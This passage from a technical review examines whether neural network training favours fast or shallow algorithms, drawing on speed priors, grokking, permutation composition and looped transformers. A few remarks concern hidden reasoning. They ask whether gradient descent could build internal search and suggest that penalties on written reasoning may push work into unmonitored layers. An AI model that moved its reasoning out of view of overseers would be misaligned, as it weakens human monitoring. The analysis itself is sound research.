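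The optimizer and the architecture also affect how soon a transformer generalizes. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Such networks often show grokking, which means they fit their training examples early but work on new ones only much later. Singh and colleagues varied where the network applied layer normalization, an operation that rescales vectors to a standard size. The delay was shortest when they normalized the MLP's input, apparently because the MLP could no longer fit the training examples by relying on the size of its input. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also shortened the delay. The four main variants all learned the same kind of solution, which represents numbers as points on a circle.

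The speed of learning can still decide which solution a network ends up with, because developers stop training at some point. When Singh and colleagues normalized only the vectors that determine the attention weights, the network had not learned to handle new examples after 10,000 passes through the data. It was still relying on memorized answers, while another variant had learned a general method.

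Mingard and colleagues' approach also doesn't distinguish a shortcut from another algorithm that computes the same function. Flipping a bit and counting both compute parity, so P(f) adds together their shares of the parameter settings. A prior that explained why networks count would have to separate the settings that compute parity according to the algorithm they use.

### Ease of learning as a speed prior in practice

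Someone who believes in a speed prior can accept most of this and reply that it matters little why training favors fast algorithms. If training almost never finds long sequential algorithms, that has the same effect as a bias toward fast ones. On this view, a network that cannot learn 100 dependent steps for parity will not learn 100 dependent steps of hidden planning either.

Ease of learning probably favours shallow solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a 120-layer network one random draw in 1,000 gives a layer weights that perform a useful step, and one in ten gives weights that leave the vectors nearly unchanged. The sequential algorithm for 100 symbols needs 100 working layers and 20 idle ones, so its share of weight space is 10⁻³²⁰. The associative algorithm needs seven working layers and 113 idle ones, so its share is 10⁻¹³⁴. The shallower solution has the larger volume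 because it leaves more of the network free. The optimizer's route may add to this effect, since Veit and colleagues found that short paths through a residual network carry most of the gradient during training.

This reply works as long as the solution that is easiest to learn is also the fastest to run, which is often not the case with a chain of thought. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning the parity of all the input bits when the network writes out intermediate steps, and a much weaker one when it answers directly. Writing out the steps takes one forward pass per symbol, so the solution that is easier to learn requires far more computation, both total and sequential. A preference for less computation would favour answering directly. Even with written steps, Liu and colleagues' networks needed a recency bias before they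 behaved like step-by-step machines.

### What makes a solution easier to reach

Developers can change what is easy to learn without changing what a network can compute, for example by choosing different starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) examines parities over almost all the input bits, in networks with one hidden layer. If every initial weight is randomly set to +1 or −1, gradient descent reaches perfect accuracy. If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, gradient descent with limited precision and a particular loss function provably fails. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem does not contradict the result for ±1 weights, because it concerns training with added perturbations.

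Intermediate labels can also make an algorithm easier to learn, as the hidden-state experiment and the theory of chain of thought both indicate. Changing the order of the training examples can even switch which algorithm a network learns. A preference for less computation should survive such changes as long as the slower and faster algorithms both fit the new training data, but a difficulty in learning the slower algorithm may disappear with a suitable curriculum.

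Whether gradient descent is likely to produce hidden reasoning depends largely on how closely internal search resembles parity. Parity is an extreme case, because an algorithm that handles 99 bits of a 100-bit string scores no better than a guess. In search, partial progress usually improves performance. A chess network that looks one move ahead plays better than one that doesn't look ahead, and looking two moves ahead is better still. Gradient descent could therefore build up a search one step at a time, even in a network that would never have found the sequential algorithm for parity.

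## Whether shortcuts save serial depth or total computation

Computing parity by counting the 1s takes fewer sequential steps than flipping a bit for each 1, but it takes more arithmetic when the network has to give an answer at every position. Explaining shortcuts by a preference for fast programs therefore requires specifying whether "fast" means fewer sequential steps or less total computation. The original speed priors penalize every operation, and by that measure the shortcut is usually slower.

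### The original speed priors

Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. It ignores running time, so a short program that runs for a billion years still counts as simple. The computer scientist Leonid Levin added a term for time:

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p), over all programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 100-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 110, and so does a 105-bit program that runs for 32 steps.

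Schmidhuber turned this idea into a prior in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He had first described it two years earlier in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where he asked what kind of computable universe an observer should expect to live in. He reasoned that anyone simulating universes would have limited computing time, so universes that take longer to compute should be less probable.

His definition uses an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) instructions. In phase 10, for instance, a four-bit program gets 64 instructions and a nine-bit program gets two. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and receives half the weight:

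S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that this sum is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to one that gives each program a simple weight. They also proposed a variant that penalises length less. The table compares both with the Solomonoff prior, which ignores time:

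| Prior | Weight of a program | If running time doubles | If the program is one bit longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2^(−ℓ) | No change | Weight halves |
| Schmidhuber | 2^(−2ℓ) / t | Weight halves | Weight falls to a quarter |
| Filan and colleagues | 2^(−ℓ) / t | Weight halves | Weight halves |

The variant gives a total weight of at most 1/t to the strings that no program can print within t steps. Filan and colleagues also proved that neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time, so developers could not simply apply one to a large network.

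In these formulas, t counts the instructions executed by a machine that runs them one at a time. Such a machine can't save time by running independent operations in parallel, so its running time measures total computation.

### The cost of 100 steps

Suppose a network must give the state of a semiautomaton after each of 100 steps. Both algorithms can do this by merging the lists of where each step sends every state. The sequential algorithm needs 99 merges, each of which uses the result of the one before, so they take 99 stages. (The 100 layers in the earlier table include one that applies the first symbol to the starting state.)

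In the associative algorithm, a position keeps merging until its block reaches back to the start. Position 1 needs no merges, position 2 needs one, positions 3 and 4 need two each, and so on up to seven for positions 65 to 100. In general, position n needs log₂ n merges, rounded up. The number of positions that still have to merge falls with each round:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
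|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 99 | 98 | 96 | 92 | 84 | 68 | 36 | 573 |

The shortcut takes about a fourteenth as many stages as the sequential algorithm but 5.8 times as many merges. If the two programs had the same length and running time were proportional to the number of merges, both speed priors would give the sequential algorithm 5.8 times the weight of the shortcut. If running time were instead proportional to the number of stages, they would give the shortcut about 14 times the weight of the sequential algorithm.

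Part of the extra work comes from having to answer at every position. If only the final state matters, the associative algorithm needs 99 merges in its seven rounds, so it saves depth without using more merges than the sequential algorithm.

Other algorithms fall in between. One merges the steps in pairs, finds the running answer at every even position by applying the same method to the 50 pairs, and then fills in the odd positions with one merge each. For 100 steps, it needs 190 merges in 12 stages. At the other extreme, a network that computes parity by giving each position its own separate count does far more arithmetic:

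| Method, with an answer at every position | Stages | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential algorithm | 99 | 99 merges |
| Pairs first, then the odd positions | 12 | 190 merges |
| Associative algorithm | 7 | 573 merges |
| Separate count at each position (parity only) | 8 | 4,950 additions and 100 remainders |

Merges can also take more computation than sequential updates. In the row of nine cells, the sequential algorithm looks up one entry per step because it tracks which cell the marker is in. Merging two lists takes nine lookups, one for each cell the marker might have started in, so the associative algorithm needs 5,157 lookups. For S5, a merge and a sequential update take the same number of lookups, because the state is itself a list of five entries.

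### Fast on which machine?

An algorithm's running time depends on how many operations the hardware can do at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard analysis that counts total computation and serial depth separately. Serial depth sets a lower bound on the running time, however many processors are available.

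The sequential algorithm takes 99 rounds with any number of processors, because it never has two merges ready at the same time. The associative algorithm takes 573 rounds with one processor and 118 with five. It becomes slightly faster than the sequential algorithm with six processors, when it takes 98 rounds, and it takes only seven with 99 processors.

Running time can differ even between machines without parallel processors, according to the 2022 review of the speed prior. A textbook example is checking whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. A machine with two memory tapes can copy the 0s to the second tape and match them against the 1s in a single pass. A machine with one tape has to go back and forth, crossing out every other remaining 0 and every other remaining 1 on each pass. This takes about ten passes for a string of 1,024 symbols. For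 a string of length n, the best running time grows in proportion to n on the first machine and n log n on the second.

A circuit's size measures its total computation, and its depth measures its serial computation. A circuit evaluates every gate on every input, so both are the same on average as in the worst case. For ordinary programs, the average and worst case can differ, because a program can stop early on easy inputs.

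A transformer's layout, like a circuit's, affects which algorithm uses less total computation, because each layer updates all 100 positions whether or not they need it. The sequential algorithm uses only one position's update per layer, so its 100 layers perform 10,000 updates, of which 100 are useful. The associative shortcut needs seven layers and 700 updates, of which 573 are useful merges. If developers removed each network's unneeded layers, the network with the shortcut would use less total computation as well as less depth.

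A prior that penalises total computation favours the sequential algorithm on a machine that does only the useful operations, such as a recurrent network that updates one state per symbol, but it favours the shortcut if it counts everything a transformer's layers do. Shortcuts are evidence for a speed prior only if serial depth or total computation influences training, and having two ways to count total computation makes it harder to tell which one does.

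### A limit on layers is not a price

The loss that gradient descent reduces in ordinary training contains no term for running time. A standard transformer can't use methods that need more depth than its layers provide, and because it runs every layer on every input, all other methods take the same amount of computation.

A penalty on each layer used would affect which method a network learns even if the network had layers to spare. If training added 0.001 to the loss for each layer used, a 27-layer method would have to make up for a penalty 0.02 larger than a seven-layer method's, however many layers the network had. A speed prior needs something that works like this penalty.

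Developers do have to account for computation when they decide how large to make a network, and they can use the same amount for depth or width. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, studied this choice with networks that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. They held the computation per move roughly constant and varied how much of it was sequential. Some networks carried an internal state from one move to the next, and others started afresh on each move.

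At the smallest budget, the best network with a carried state had four layers, and the best one without it had eight and scored worse. At the largest budget, networks without a carried state were still improving at 16 layers, while networks with a carried state stopped benefiting from added layers after two to four. Anokhin and colleagues also found that a two-layer network with a carried state began with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves. A network with few layers can therefore do a long calculation by spreading it over many moves. The study compared designs chosen by researchers, so it does not show that gradient descent favors fewer layers within a given design.

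### Weight decay and competition for width

Weight decay is the most likely source of a hidden penalty, because many developers use it and it penalises something in every network, though what it penalises depends on whether layers share weights.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, analysed a looped transformer whose weights have limited precision and which can run for as many loops as it likes. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proved that, for functions with large K, the smallest total weight with which the network can compute the function is close to

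K / log₂ K,

measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 units. Running time does not appear in the formula. The network has a unit that tells it when to stop, but stopping after ten loops requires no less weight than stopping after ten million. In this setting, weight decay is a preference for short programs, like the Solomonoff prior, and not for fast ones.

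The result applies to the network with the smallest possible weights, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that, under common assumptions about network weights, the link to short programs does not extend to all networks that fit the data.

A standard transformer has separate weights for each layer. The sequential algorithm for 100 steps needs nonzero weights in 100 layers, while the associative algorithm needs them in seven. The other layers can have weights of zero and pass their vectors along unchanged. If each working layer needs about the same total weight, weight decay would favour the shortcut. In a looped transformer, either algorithm can reuse one set of weights across layers, so this advantage would mostly disappear.

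That penalizes depth indirectly, but not total operations. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so the 99 merges in the first round need no more weight than a single merge. This is also only a conjecture about the size of the weights. Researchers could test it by training deep transformers with and without weight decay, and with and without shared weights, on sequences short enough for the sequential algorithm to fit in the available layers.

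A different penalty might track total operations. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks and a measure that counts each weight according to its size and its effect on the output. In its simpler form, the measure is

R = Σᵢ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖,

where θᵢ is a weight and the second factor is how strongly the output f responds to it. The idea is that a network with a small R can lose most of its connections without much change in its output. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε, so a network with R = 10 needs roughly 10,000 connections for an error of 0.1. The full proof uses a more complicated measure, and it relates a small value of that measure to a small circuit.

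If training minimised Jacot's measure, it would therefore come close to minimising the number of operations, but the resulting circuit could still be as large as the square of the smallest one. The square of 99 is 9,801, so this guarantee would not rule out the associative algorithm, which uses 573 merges to the sequential algorithm's 99. The measure also differs from ordinary weight decay, which counts every weight by its size alone. Jacot leaves finding a version that gradient descent could provably minimise as a goal for future work.

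Competition between tasks may also penalize methods that use more of the network. A language model has to predict many kinds of text with the same layers, and hidden units that it uses for one task are less available for others, so a method that uses fewer of them might lower the overall loss. Suppose a network tracks a marker in a row of nine cells with two possible moves. The sequential algorithm needs a table of all 18 combinations of cell and move in each of 100 layers, or 1,800 entries in total. The general associative algorithm needs on the order of 9² = 81 units per merge, or 567 over seven layers. For S5, where one merge takes about 100 hidden units in either algorithm, the totals are about 10,000 for the sequential algorithm and 700 for the associative one.

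These rough figures favour the shortcut, but they don't account for units that tasks might share. Shortcuts can also appear without competition between tasks. Liu and colleagues trained each network on a single automaton, so no other task needed the space, and the networks still learned shallow solutions, though they had too few layers to run the sequential algorithm.

### Training with an explicit charge

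Developers can also penalize computation deliberately. In adaptive halting, a network decides after each layer or loop whether to continue, and its training loss can include a penalty for each extra one. In early exit, a network answers from an intermediate layer once its confidence is high enough. Musat's looped transformer can stop, but nothing in its weight norm rewards stopping sooner, so the ability to stop does not by itself penalize computation.

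Developers can penalise the length of a model's written reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides such a penalty among the reasoning steps based on how much each step raises the model's estimated probability of the correct answer. In an ordinary chain of thought, each token depends on the ones before it, so the number of tokens measures both serial depth and total computation, and a penalty on length reduces both.

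Parallel reasoning separates them. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model to split its reasoning into threads that it generates at the same time and then joins. They rewarded correct answers with 1 point plus a bonus for parallelism:

bonus = the smaller of 0.2 and 0.5 × (1 − longest chain / total tokens).

Three correct answers show what this formula pays for:

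| Correct answer | Total tokens | Longest chain | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sequential | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Partly parallel | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.1 |
| More parallel | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.2 |

The short answer has the shortest chain and uses half the tokens, but it gets no bonus. The bonus increases with the share of the work that runs in parallel, so an answer that uses more total computation can get a larger one.

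The trained model averaged 71.9% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. On the five benchmarks for which Lian and colleagues list speedups, its answers were 1.14 to 1.53 times faster, measured in tokens along the longest chain. The trained model therefore nearly matched the ordinary model's accuracy while doing less of its reasoning in sequence.

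The training also showed that a small bonus for parallelism can have a strong effect when answers are equally good. A common version of the training method rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. When every answer in a group was correct, the bonus was the only difference between them, and the rescaling made it large. The model then became more parallel but less accurate, until Lian and colleagues removed the rescaling. A speed prior is also supposed to choose among solutions that fit the data equally well, but here the researchers had written the preference into the reward.

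In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward that includes the length of the longest token path and reported an average speedup of about 1.7 times, with competitive accuracy. They distinguish between splitting a problem into parts that are all necessary and trying several possible solutions at once. When they analyzed reasoning by the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 on the first 100 problems of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, 65.5% of the steps that could run in parallel were attempts at alternative solutions. Much of this reasoning is a search through alternatives, and penalizing the longest token path does not discourage trying them in parallel.

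Parallel attempts use tokens that a single line of reasoning might use better. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a competitive programming model scored about 0.49 when it spent 160,000 tokens repeatedly checking and improving one solution, and about 0.45 when it spent them on separate solutions and picked the best. Combining the two methods did better still. Of the two, a developer who pays for tokens would prefer improving one solution at this budget, while one who needs answers quickly might prefer parallel attempts.

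None of these penalties on text apply to the layers inside each forward pass. A penalty on written reasoning might even encourage a model to do more of its work within those layers, since shorter text lowers the penalty and deeper use of the network doesn't raise it.

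## Whether transformers with enough layers still choose parallel algorithms

Ordinary training doesn't penalize a transformer for using more layers in a forward pass, but it may still favour shallow algorithms. To test this, researchers have to look inside trained networks and identify the algorithm each one runs. The sequential and associative algorithms give the same answers, so measuring accuracy can't distinguish them.

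In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) listed the algorithms a transformer could use to compose permutations, predicted what each would look like inside the model, and compared the predictions with trained models.

### Four algorithms and the traces they leave

Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 rearrangements for both S3 and S5, and trained on 90% of them. In most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, an open 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it to give the state after every rearrangement. They also used GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some pretrained and some starting from random weights.

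Besides the sequential and associative algorithms, another candidate solves S3 at constant depth. S3 is equivalent to the car on a circle with three positions instead of four, because every rearrangement of three objects corresponds to a drive, a U-turn or both. Counting the U-turns and then the drives therefore solves S3 too.

The last candidate, the parity-associative algorithm, uses only the first of these counts. Whether an arrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach doesn't depend on the route, so a network can find the parity of the current state by counting the odd rearrangements. That leaves three possible states out of six in S3, or 60 out of 120 in S5. The network then finds the right one by combining blocks.

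To tell the candidates apart, Li and colleagues used activation patching, replacing some of a network's internal vectors with vectors from a different input to see how the output changes. They took two sequences that differed only in their first rearrangement and so ended in different states. They ran the model on the second sequence, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at every position up to a cut-off with those from the first sequence. If the answer switched to that of the first sequence, the information about the first rearrangement was still within those positions at that layer. By varying the layer and the cut-off, they could follow this information through the network.

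They also trained a probe at each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the state from the network's vectors. After four layers, a probe should succeed at about four of the 100 positions if the model works sequentially and at about 16 if it combines blocks. After six layers, those numbers should be six and 64.

| Algorithm | Where information about the first rearrangement has got to | Where a probe can read the state |
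|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position further with each layer | At one more position with each layer |
| Constant depth (S3 only) | The end of the sequence, within a few layers | At every position after a few layers |
| Associative | Twice as far with each layer | At twice as many positions with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Parity reaches the end within a few layers, and the rest travels twice as far with each layer | Parity at every position after a few layers, the full state at twice as many positions with each layer |

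### What the models learned

For both S3 and S5, the traces fell into two clusters, which matched the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could end up in different clusters. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of the constant-depth algorithm.

Other observations also support the distinction between the two clusters. In parity-associative models trained on S3, a probe at around the second layer gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity could be decoded there. Some early attention heads in these models attended mostly to odd rearrangements. One did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in an associative model did so at more than about 3%. The vectors for the six final states also formed a triangular prism, with the even states on one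 triangular face and the odd states on the other. In associative models, attention formed a rough tree in which each layer reached further back than the one before. Li and colleagues caution that the traces are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, and that the actual mechanisms are probably messier.

The absence of a sequential algorithm is weak evidence about what training favors. Pythia-160M can run only about 12 sequential steps, and even the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers, could not get halfway through 100 steps. A deeper model could have used a slower hybrid, such as the 27-layer method that works through blocks of four. Li and colleagues found that size had little effect on which of the two algorithms a model learned, but for this comparison they sorted the models by how accuracy fell with sequence length, which would not necessarily reveal a hybrid.

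The constant-depth algorithm is a better test, because all the models had enough layers for it. It needs only the two counts, while the associative algorithm needs seven rounds. The parity-associative models learned the first count and could have finished within a few more layers by adding up the drives. Instead they combined blocks, which saves no layers compared with the associative algorithm alone. So training does not always settle on the solution with the least serial depth.

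That counts against a strict preference for minimal depth. A weaker preference could still favour seven layers over 100 without pushing a model from seven layers to three. The constant-depth algorithm may also be hard to learn. An MLP has to compute the remainder after dividing by 3 of a sum that can be anywhere from −100 to 100, and transformers already have trouble with parity, which is the remainder after dividing by 2.

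Shallow solutions can also require a wider network. *Sequential Group Composition* proves that a two-layer network without attention needs a width on the order of 2ᵏ to compose k rearrangements perfectly, or about a million for 20 rearrangements. Networks with more layers can avoid this by using the associative algorithm. For solvable tasks such as S3, transformers also have a shallow solution that needs less width.

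### What decides between two algorithms of similar depth

In experiments by Li and colleagues, architecture and starting weights had the most effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when they started from pretrained weights and the parity-associative one when they started from random weights.

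Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models first trained to predict only the parity of the final state went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Randomly initialized models first trained to predict the next symbol in documents of S3 symbols with an artificial topic structure always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents of random symbols did not affect which algorithm the models learned.

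A preference for less computation can't easily explain these shifts, because the final task was the same and the two algorithms need about the same number of layers. The shifts fit better with the idea that training finds whichever algorithm is easiest to reach from its starting point. The models that learned the associative algorithm also learned faster and generally kept their accuracy on longer sequences.

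One experiment came close to testing the sequential algorithm as well. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 symbols of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. A 12-layer model has enough layers to process 10 symbols one at a time, so at first it could have learned either a sequential or a parallel algorithm. Two of the models ended up with the associative algorithm and three with the parity-associative one, about the same split as without the curriculum. But for the early stages, Li and colleagues report only the models' accuracy at each length, so a model could have worked step by step on 10 symbols and switched to a parallel algorithm later.

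### Networks with as many layers as steps

An earlier paper, *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), tested networks with as many layers as the task had steps. Each network received a shuffled list of short assignments, such as "c = −b; a = +1; b = −a", and had to give the value of every variable, here a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1. The obvious method is to start from the variable with a known value and follow the chain. With 12 variables and 12 layers, a network has just about enough layers to do this one variable at a time.

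Zhang, Backurs and colleagues compared two language models from Google. BERT has separate weights in each of its 12 layers, while ALBERT applies one set of weights 12 times. Both learned chains of 12 variables from 120,000 training sentences. When trained with labels for only the first six variables, ALBERT was almost always right about the next two as well, while BERT did only slightly better than guessing on the seventh.

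Probes at each layer suggested why. In ALBERT, the number of variables that a probe could read grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, as it would if each layer resolved about one variable. The relation was less linear in BERT, whose layers have separate weights. So in this test, BERT had about enough layers for the sequential algorithm but seems to have used something else.

Other results in the study also suggest that these networks did not need one layer per step. Networks with fewer than 12 layers learned chains of 12, and the minimum depth seemed to grow more slowly than chain length. Pretrained 12-layer BERT models did especially well on chains of 20, which they could not have solved by working out one variable per layer. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks may have learned a more compact method.

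When trained from random weights, both BERT and ALBERT improved on the last variable in the chain earlier than on almost all the others. Their accuracy on it then dropped and later rose together with the rest. The last variable's value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even, and a network can recognize that variable because it appears only once. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues infer that the networks first learned to count minus signs and then switched to a method that worked for every variable.

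Counting is the shallower way to compute the last variable, so a preference for low serial depth would not explain a switch away from it. A preference for less total computation might, because a network that has already followed the chain to the eleventh variable needs only one more step to get the twelfth. But the evidence consists of accuracy curves, and the network may still do some counting.

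Pretrained models did not learn the last variable early. Their attention heads already linked each token to identical tokens and to its neighbours, which is how information has to move along the chain. To test whether this was the reason, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks on random sequences until some heads had the same two attention patterns. These networks also avoided the counting method, although they had never seen real text. So changing what a network could do at the start was enough to change which solution it learned first.

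Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, used a shorter version of the task, with chains of four for training and six for testing. BERT could learn chains of four with two layers if it had enough attention heads, while ALBERT needed at least four layers. This is what one would expect if BERT combined pairs and ALBERT took one step per layer, though two data points can't establish that they did.

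Redman and colleagues then looked at networks with six layers and one attention head per layer, which had more layers than they needed. In ALBERT, each assignment attended mainly to the one before it in the chain, as in a step-by-step method. In BERT's later layers, every output attended to the same token in the first assignment. ALBERT models with at least six layers were nearly perfect on the fifth variable, but BERT models generally failed on it.

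This is the closest these experiments come to showing an ordinary transformer that has more layers than steps and still does not work sequentially. But Redman and colleagues did not intervene on the attention patterns, and they acknowledge that the step-by-step reading of ALBERT needs a causal test. They also use "shortcut" for any solution that does not generalize, so BERT's pattern might come from a correct shallow algorithm or from a statistical shortcut that happens to work on chains of four.

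Sharing weights across layers seems to help ALBERT in itself, not only by reducing the number of weights. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues tested this by shrinking BERT's vectors until it had about as many weights as ALBERT. The smaller BERT did not learn even the training lengths, and its accuracy on the third variable was still at chance after 200 passes through the data.

### Networks that repeat the same layers

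Weight sharing changes how hard each algorithm is to express. In the associative algorithm, each position attends twice as far back with each round, so each layer does something slightly different. A network that repeats one block has to compute the current distance from something that changes between loops, whereas the sequential algorithm needs the same small update every time.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained about 170 small looped transformers, most with a block of two layers, on sequences of up to 32 symbols from several tasks, and varied how many loops each network could run. For each position, they recorded the loop after which the answer stopped changing. This number should grow with the logarithm of the position if the network uses the associative algorithm, and in proportion to the position if it uses a sequential one.

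It grew in proportion. On S4 and A5, every network that learned the task solved the sequence from left to right, a fixed number of positions per loop. The speed depended on how many loops the network had in training:

| Loops during training on S4 | Layers applied to 32 symbols | Positions solved per loop | Loops needed for 32 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per symbol | 128 | 0.51 | About 63 |
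| One per symbol | 64 | 1.00 | 32 |
| One per two symbols | 32 | 2.00 | 16 |
| One per four symbols | 16 | 4.00 | 8 |

The associative algorithm would need five rounds. Across 23 networks, the speed almost exactly matched the slowest that would finish in time. With twice as many loops as symbols, the networks used two loops, or four layers, on each position. This is close to the opposite of what a preference for low serial depth predicts.

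Zhang, Hu and colleagues confirmed that the moving boundary was part of the calculation. They replaced the vector at one position in one loop with a vector from another input and let the network continue. The errors spread only to later positions, and positions that the boundary had already passed were unaffected by changes further back.

The networks did not find the associative algorithm even when they had few loops. In one set of runs, a sequence of 32 symbols got about eight loops, or 16 layers, which is more than enough for the five rounds of merging the algorithm needs. Networks trained this way on S4 solved about two positions per loop and ran out of loops before the end of the sequence. They got 69% of positions right with eight loops and 97% with 16. Giving the networks position numbers, which should help them look back a particular distance, did not change their method.

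Zhang, Hu and colleagues took S4 networks that had learned to solve 2.4 positions per loop and continued training them with one loop per symbol. In all four runs, ordinary training moved the networks to a slower method that solved 1.2 positions per loop.

The fast method may not have suited the new training conditions equally well, though. Networks trained with few loops got worse when they ran on after finishing. On 32 symbols, their accuracy fell from 97% with 16 loops to 85% with 32 loops. Slowing down may have been the easiest way to avoid this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not search for faster solutions that were equally easy to train, so they describe the match between speed and available loops as a regularity, not proof of how training selects solutions.

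Parity was an exception. Networks solved at least 1 to 1.5 positions per loop regardless of how many loops they had, then idled. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that attention can combine more than one bit without added complexity, so a slower method would not be simpler.

In their other experiments, success depended heavily on how the networks were trained. Only 8 of 22 networks learned A5 when they started from random weights with one loop per symbol. None learned S5 under the standard curriculum, which began with short sequences. The difficulty was the size of the table needed to combine two rearrangements, which has 14,400 entries for S5 and 3,600 for A5, rather than the depth S5 requires, since A5 is non-solvable too. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues first trained networks on pairs alone for an extended period, all ten runs learned S5. Forcing a sequential order by revealing one symbol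 per loop worked for parity but failed on A5 and S5.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that sharing weights switches training from a parallel algorithm to a sequential one, but they measured only the sequential half of that comparison. For ordinary transformers, they cite the shallow networks of Liu and colleagues, whose algorithms remain mostly unidentified, so the traces that Li and colleagues found are better support. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did vary the number of different weight sets in 12-layer networks while keeping the total number of weights fixed. Networks with three or more sets failed to learn A5. Fully shared networks learned it but got only 10% of positions right on sequences of 64 symbols.

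### When looped networks skip steps

Looped networks do not always compute every state. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two kinds of looped transformer, each with a block of three layers, using only the final answer as a label. One task was to follow a given list of relations from a starting entity, where no relation sends two entities to the same one. This task is a form of permutation composition.

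In one design, the network ran one loop per input token. On this task it kept the current entity at a fixed position and applied one relation per loop, and a readout recovered the correct entity at every loop, even on inputs longer than those in training. When Liang and colleagues swapped in an entity from a different example, the network applied the next relation to that entity, which is strong evidence that it was working step by step. With inputs of 12 tokens, it ran 36 layers to follow 11 relations, though four rounds of merging would have been enough. In the other design, the number of loops did not depend on input length, and a boundary moved along the sequence by one or two positions per loop.

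Another task let the networks discard information. The network starts with a number and, at each step, multiplies it by an input, adds 1, and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. Suppose the modulus is 50 and two successive inputs are 10 and 5. A starting value of 7 becomes 21 and then 6, and a starting value of 8 becomes 31 and then also 6. Nothing before these two inputs affects the result, just as a marker's earlier moves along a row of cells stop mattering once it hits a wall. With a modulus of 11, this happens only when an input is a multiple of 11.

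Both designs handled longer sequences much more often when the modulus was a composite number such as 50 than when it was prime. In several successful cases, Liang and colleagues could recover the early intermediate states only weakly or not at all. They conclude that a correct answer on longer sequences does not show that a network followed every step.

Failing to read out a state does not prove that it is absent, but the pattern fits well with the idea that training favors what is easier to learn. A network that can ignore some distinctions has less to learn and less to preserve from one loop to the next. Skipping states also saved no computation in these experiments, because the network ran every loop either way.

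A transformer that loops over its layers still processes all positions of the input together. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that tracking a state indefinitely, under an arbitrary update rule, requires the computation at each symbol to depend on the one before, which rules out such parallel processing during training. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), some layers pass a state from each symbol to the next. On sequences of S5 swaps eight times longer than those in training, this network reached 97% accuracy on the final state, while an ordinary transformer, also with eight layers, stayed below 1%, about what guessing among the 120 states would give.

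When the state passed forward only once every four symbols, accuracy on 64-symbol sequences stayed at 99% for parity but fell from 100% to 20% for S5. The transformers apparently learned a parallel method for short stretches of parity but no reliable one for S5, even though two rounds of merging can in theory combine four swaps. This suggests that the associative algorithm is not always easy to learn either.

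### An experiment that would separate the explanations

These studies provide clearer evidence about looped networks than about ordinary ones. None of them trained an ordinary transformer with many more layers than the sequential solution has steps, on a task with known sequential and parallel solutions, and then intervened on its vectors to identify the algorithm it had learned.

An experiment could use sequences of 16 permutations from S3 and S5, with a label at every position. The sequential algorithm would take 16 layers, the associative algorithm four, and the constant-depth algorithm for S3 about two. Researchers would train networks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers. Those with 16 or more would have enough layers for the sequential algorithm, so the data would not force them to learn a shortcut.

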